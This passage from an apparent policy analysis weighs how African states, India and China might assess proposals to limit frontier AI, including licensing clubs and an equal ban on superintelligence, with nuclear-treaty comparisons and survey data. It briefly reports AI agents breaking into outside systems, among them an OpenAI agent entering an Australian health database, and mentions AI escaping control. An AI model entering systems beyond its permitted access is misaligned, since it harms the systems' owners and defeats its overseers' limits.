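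The equal-burdens test is that no country may keep doing what a rule forbids others to do. Of the tests, it has the weakest support in what African states, India and China have said about frontier AI. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping implies it, as does India's request that rules on military AI not entrench existing technological divides. Some civil-society groups in developing countries want rich states to bear heavier duties, as in climate agreements, so equal burdens may be the least these governments would accept.

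African states, India and China have all asked for AI governance at the UN. But binding authority at the UN can conflict with an equal voice for every state. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions do not bind companies or governments. The Security Council can bind everyone, and Brown argued that AI falls within its remit when it affects war or sovereignty. However, Liberia holds its Council seat for only two years, while the United States and China have permanent seats with vetoes. The Council used its binding power in 2004, when its 15 members required every state to adopt laws against helping non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Some developing countries objected that the Council was legislating for them.

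### The four designs

The tests give different results for the four designs. In the table, "stated" means a government has publicly taken the position described. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the government's other demands, and the government might well disagree with it.

| Design | African states | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal between two powers | Inferred: fails on voice, benefits, burdens and UN authority | Inferred: fails on the same four | Stated: willing to hold talks with Washington |
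| Club that licenses existing developers | Inferred: fails on voice, benefits, burdens and UN authority | Inferred: fails on burdens and UN authority, but India might get a seat | Stated: opposes exclusive groups in technology |
| Equal ban on all | Inferred: passes on burdens; peaceful use depends on where the limit is | Inferred: passes on burdens; a low limit fails on peaceful use | Inferred: passes on burdens, at a high cost to Chinese laboratories |
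| Equal ban with shared benefits | Inferred: can pass all five | Inferred: can pass all five if the limit leaves room for national models | Inferred: can pass all five, at the same high cost |

Ten of the twelve entries are inferred, and the two stated ones concern talks and exclusive groups in general. China has agreed to discuss AI with the United States, a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit on its own laboratories. A treaty between the two would also be an exclusive group of the kind Fu criticises, with the fewest possible members, so China would have to explain why it was acceptable. It could perhaps do so by taking the text to the UN afterwards, but other governments would still receive a finished document.

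India's response to the club is the least certain. By joining Pax Silica, India showed that it will enter a selective American-led group when the terms suit it, despite its support for universal forums at the UN. An offer of membership might therefore matter more to India than the tests the club fails. Most African governments are unlikely to get such an offer, so their objections would probably last longer.

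Who issues the licences also matters. Stanciuc reported that Bengio called for frontier licensing at the Security Council. A UN licensing body in which all members had a vote could meet the criteria of voice and UN authority, which an American body would fail. It could still fail on burdens if only companies that already had frontier models could realistically qualify for a licence.

If a ban applied equally to all countries, developing countries' say in it and the UN's authority over it would depend on where governments negotiated it. Whether it protected peaceful uses of AI would depend on its details. The African Union counts lack of access to AI as a risk, so it would have reason to object if a limit on dangerous training also made ordinary computing centres harder to build. A ban that applied only to the largest projects in the world would be much easier for it to accept.

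### If the leaders freeze their advantage

Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping and MK's about a frozen hierarchy both reflect a suspicion that the leading countries and companies want a limit because they are ahead. The proposals themselves lend this suspicion some support. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead and would keep export controls on China. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese companies keep models larger than any that a newcomer could train. Washington also switched off foreigners' access to two models in June 2026, which would give other governments further reason to doubt that the United States would share control of the next ones.

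Developing countries could express this reading largely in terms Fu has already used, in his objections to exclusive circles and to an AI that serves only the rich. Clément Delangue's warning about the asymmetry of powerful AI also supports this reading, even though his company is American.

The suspicion that a global limit on AI is meant to lock in an American lead fits some American companies better than it fits the American government. Trump told the General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and he has dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", according to Dunya News. A government that wanted a limit for that purpose would not normally work so hard to prevent one. It might come to support a limit if China caught up, and developing countries would then be right to question its reasons.

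A limit can also narrow the gap between leaders and followers, rather than preserve it as the hostile reading assumes. If everyone must stop at the same level of capability, the leaders stop first and the others can keep catching up. By the draft treaty's estimate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a ninth of the leaders' computing power would reach a fixed ceiling about two years after them. Without a ceiling, the leaders would move further ahead during those two years.

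This reply works only if the ceiling also applies to the leaders and the followers can reach it. A low limit on computation would stop Indian developers well short of models OpenAI already has, and restrictions on research would remove the efficiency gains that make catching up possible. Under a club, the leaders could also keep building. The suspicion is therefore well founded for a club and for some versions of an equal ban, but it should mostly not apply to a ban on superintelligence that leaves current frontier models within everyone's reach.

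### A risk they did not choose

Bengio told the Security Council that it faced a threat "that none of its members would choose, that none can contain alone". The argument is even stronger for countries outside the Council that have no frontier developer. Malawi, for example, cannot build superintelligence, has no say over whether an American company does, and could not protect itself if the system escaped control. A ban would reduce a danger that Malawi did not create, without taking away any option it could use.

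On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no frontier laboratory either. Developing countries also have health ministries with databases on the internet, and most are poorer and less well defended than Australia.

According to Xinhua, Bengio listed concentration of power as a third major threat, alongside misuse and loss of control. A company that controlled a superintelligent system would have far more power than any company has now, and governments that care little about loss of control might support a restriction to prevent this. Sierra Leone had raised the same fear about concentration of power in the Council in 2025.

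The favourable reading underestimates what some governments think they would give up. The World Bank has said that AI could let developing countries achieve a century of development in a decade, if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. If that depends on more powerful AI, delay would hurt them more than it would hurt a rich country like Switzerland. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A health minister in Burkina Faso might reasonably accept more risk than a Swiss one for a technology that could produce a better malaria vaccine five years sooner.

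Much of the benefit probably does not require superintelligence. The International Monetary Fund estimates that sub-Saharan Africa could gain about 4% over ten years under the right conditions, or roughly 0.4% a year, according to Reuters. The World Bank's conditions concern power lines, internet access and training, and a ban on superintelligence would not stop anyone from providing these. Malaria is a harder case because a better vaccine may need new science. But many people who die of it today never received drugs or bed nets that already exist, and a more capable model would not deliver those by itself.

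A government must also believe the danger is real before it gives up anything to avoid it. The African and Indian texts since 2023 contain fairly little about loss of control, and Delangue told the Council that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions. A government that considers the danger remote may not accept even a small loss of freedom to build its own AI. Concerns about concentrated power are more widespread, so advocates of a ban might find it easier to start with those.

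The ban might also fail to hold. A developing country could accept inspections at its university, comply fully, and still face superintelligence from a secret project in another country. Its government would depend on American and Chinese compliance without being able to check it, unless the treaty gave all members access to the inspectors' findings. Sharing those findings would cost far less than providing computing centres or cash, and it would make the favourable reading considerably easier to defend.

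### India and the nuclear treaty

India has faced a similar choice before. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members had to renounce nuclear weapons in return for a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise, with no deadline, to negotiate disarmament. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and nuclear weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister in December, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

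A licensing club for AI would share the feature of the nuclear treaty that India disliked most, since existing developers could keep building while latecomers needed their approval. It would be somewhat more open than the treaty, because a new company could in principle pass the tests, whereas the treaty has no way to recognise a sixth nuclear-weapon state. An equal ban would differ much more, because nobody has superintelligence yet and so no country would keep a technology that others had renounced. India accepted that kind of rule for chemical weapons when it joined the 1993 convention, which bans them for everyone. It allowed international inspections and had destroyed its stockpile by 2009.

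However, India's objection to inequality has not made it a reliable supporter of equal bans. India already had nuclear weapons when it stayed out of the 2017 treaty that prohibits them for all countries. In 2008, after American lobbying, the countries that control nuclear exports let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which stayed the same for everyone else. If the United States offered India membership in an AI club, India could likewise accept an exception for itself while the restrictions on other countries remained.

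Nearly every African state joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its unequal terms, and South Africa dismantled its own weapons before joining in 1991. Governments will evidently accept an unequal treaty if they think the alternative is more dangerous or the consequences of staying out are too severe. A prediction that African states would reject any unfair AI restriction therefore seems too confident.

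### Divisions within the Global South

*The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai by Cai and Guan (2026), sorts developing countries by their capabilities and by what they want from governance. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian states try to balance different sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have enough resources to seek technological and regulatory autonomy, while Pacific and Caribbean islands rely heavily on templates from the UN and regional bodies.

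Cai and Guan treat capability as the main explanation because it determines which choices a government has. If they are right, countries would react quite differently to the same restriction. India and the UAE, which want to build national models, would probably worry most about the limit on training. Zambia might care more about the price of computing power, and Fiji about whether someone supplied a workable law and the staff to apply it. These are inferences, since Cai and Guan do not test their types against a proposal to ban superintelligence.

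The types are also broad. Iluobe and Selvan rated Morocco's and Nigeria's AI strategies high on safety and Zambia's low, but a label for most of the African Union treats the three as similar. Describing small islands as users of other people's templates may underestimate them. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, led the successful campaign for the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on states' climate obligations. Island states have little prospect of building frontier AI and long experience of a global danger that others created, so they could be among the first supporters of an equal ban.

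Cai and Guan do not expect the Global South to become a third pole beside the United States and China soon. They think its countries are more likely to cooperate loosely on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They do not list a limit on superintelligence, which suggests that advocates of a limit could not count on an existing coalition. Those advocates would have more success if they tied the limit to something on the list, as MK does by pairing a pause with wider access.

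The Fudan report also concludes that inclusive governance depends on "not seats at the table but capability provision". This conclusion is convenient for China, which offers courses and open models and would not have to give up any influence over the rules. It is also partly right, because a government that cannot evaluate a model gains little from a vote on how to test it. But a seat matters more than usual under a restriction, because the treaty would determine what capability a country was allowed to build. A free computing centre would not make up for the lack of a seat if two other governments could close it.

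### What opinion surveys add

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries gives some idea of how much domestic pressure governments would face. Across those countries, a median of about 34% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned. A median of about 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% who trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. In India, almost nine in ten trusted their own country.

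These figures support the demand for a say in drafting, because the two governments that would run a deal between powers were the least trusted of the four choices. However, the figures do not reflect opinion in developing countries alone, because the medians combine countries such as Kenya and Nigeria with Germany and Japan.

Another 2025 study, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In emerging economies, 57% were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. A politician in an emerging economy may therefore hear less demand for restraint than one in Europe. But people who trust AI can still want rules for it, and about 70% of all respondents thought regulation was necessary.

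Neither survey asked about a ban on superintelligence, and liking a translation app does not show whether someone would support one. The Future of Life Institute's poll did ask about a ban, but only in the United States. Many people also had little to base an opinion on, since only about 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. The Melbourne study used online panels, which leave out people without internet access, including most Africans. Both surveys took place before AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, so opinions may have changed.

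It would be more useful for pollsters to ask people in Lagos or Dhaka whether they would accept a ban on superintelligence that left today's AI tools available. They could then repeat the question with foreign inspections added, and again with guaranteed access to computing power. If support changed sharply between versions, governments would learn which of the five tests their citizens cared about most.
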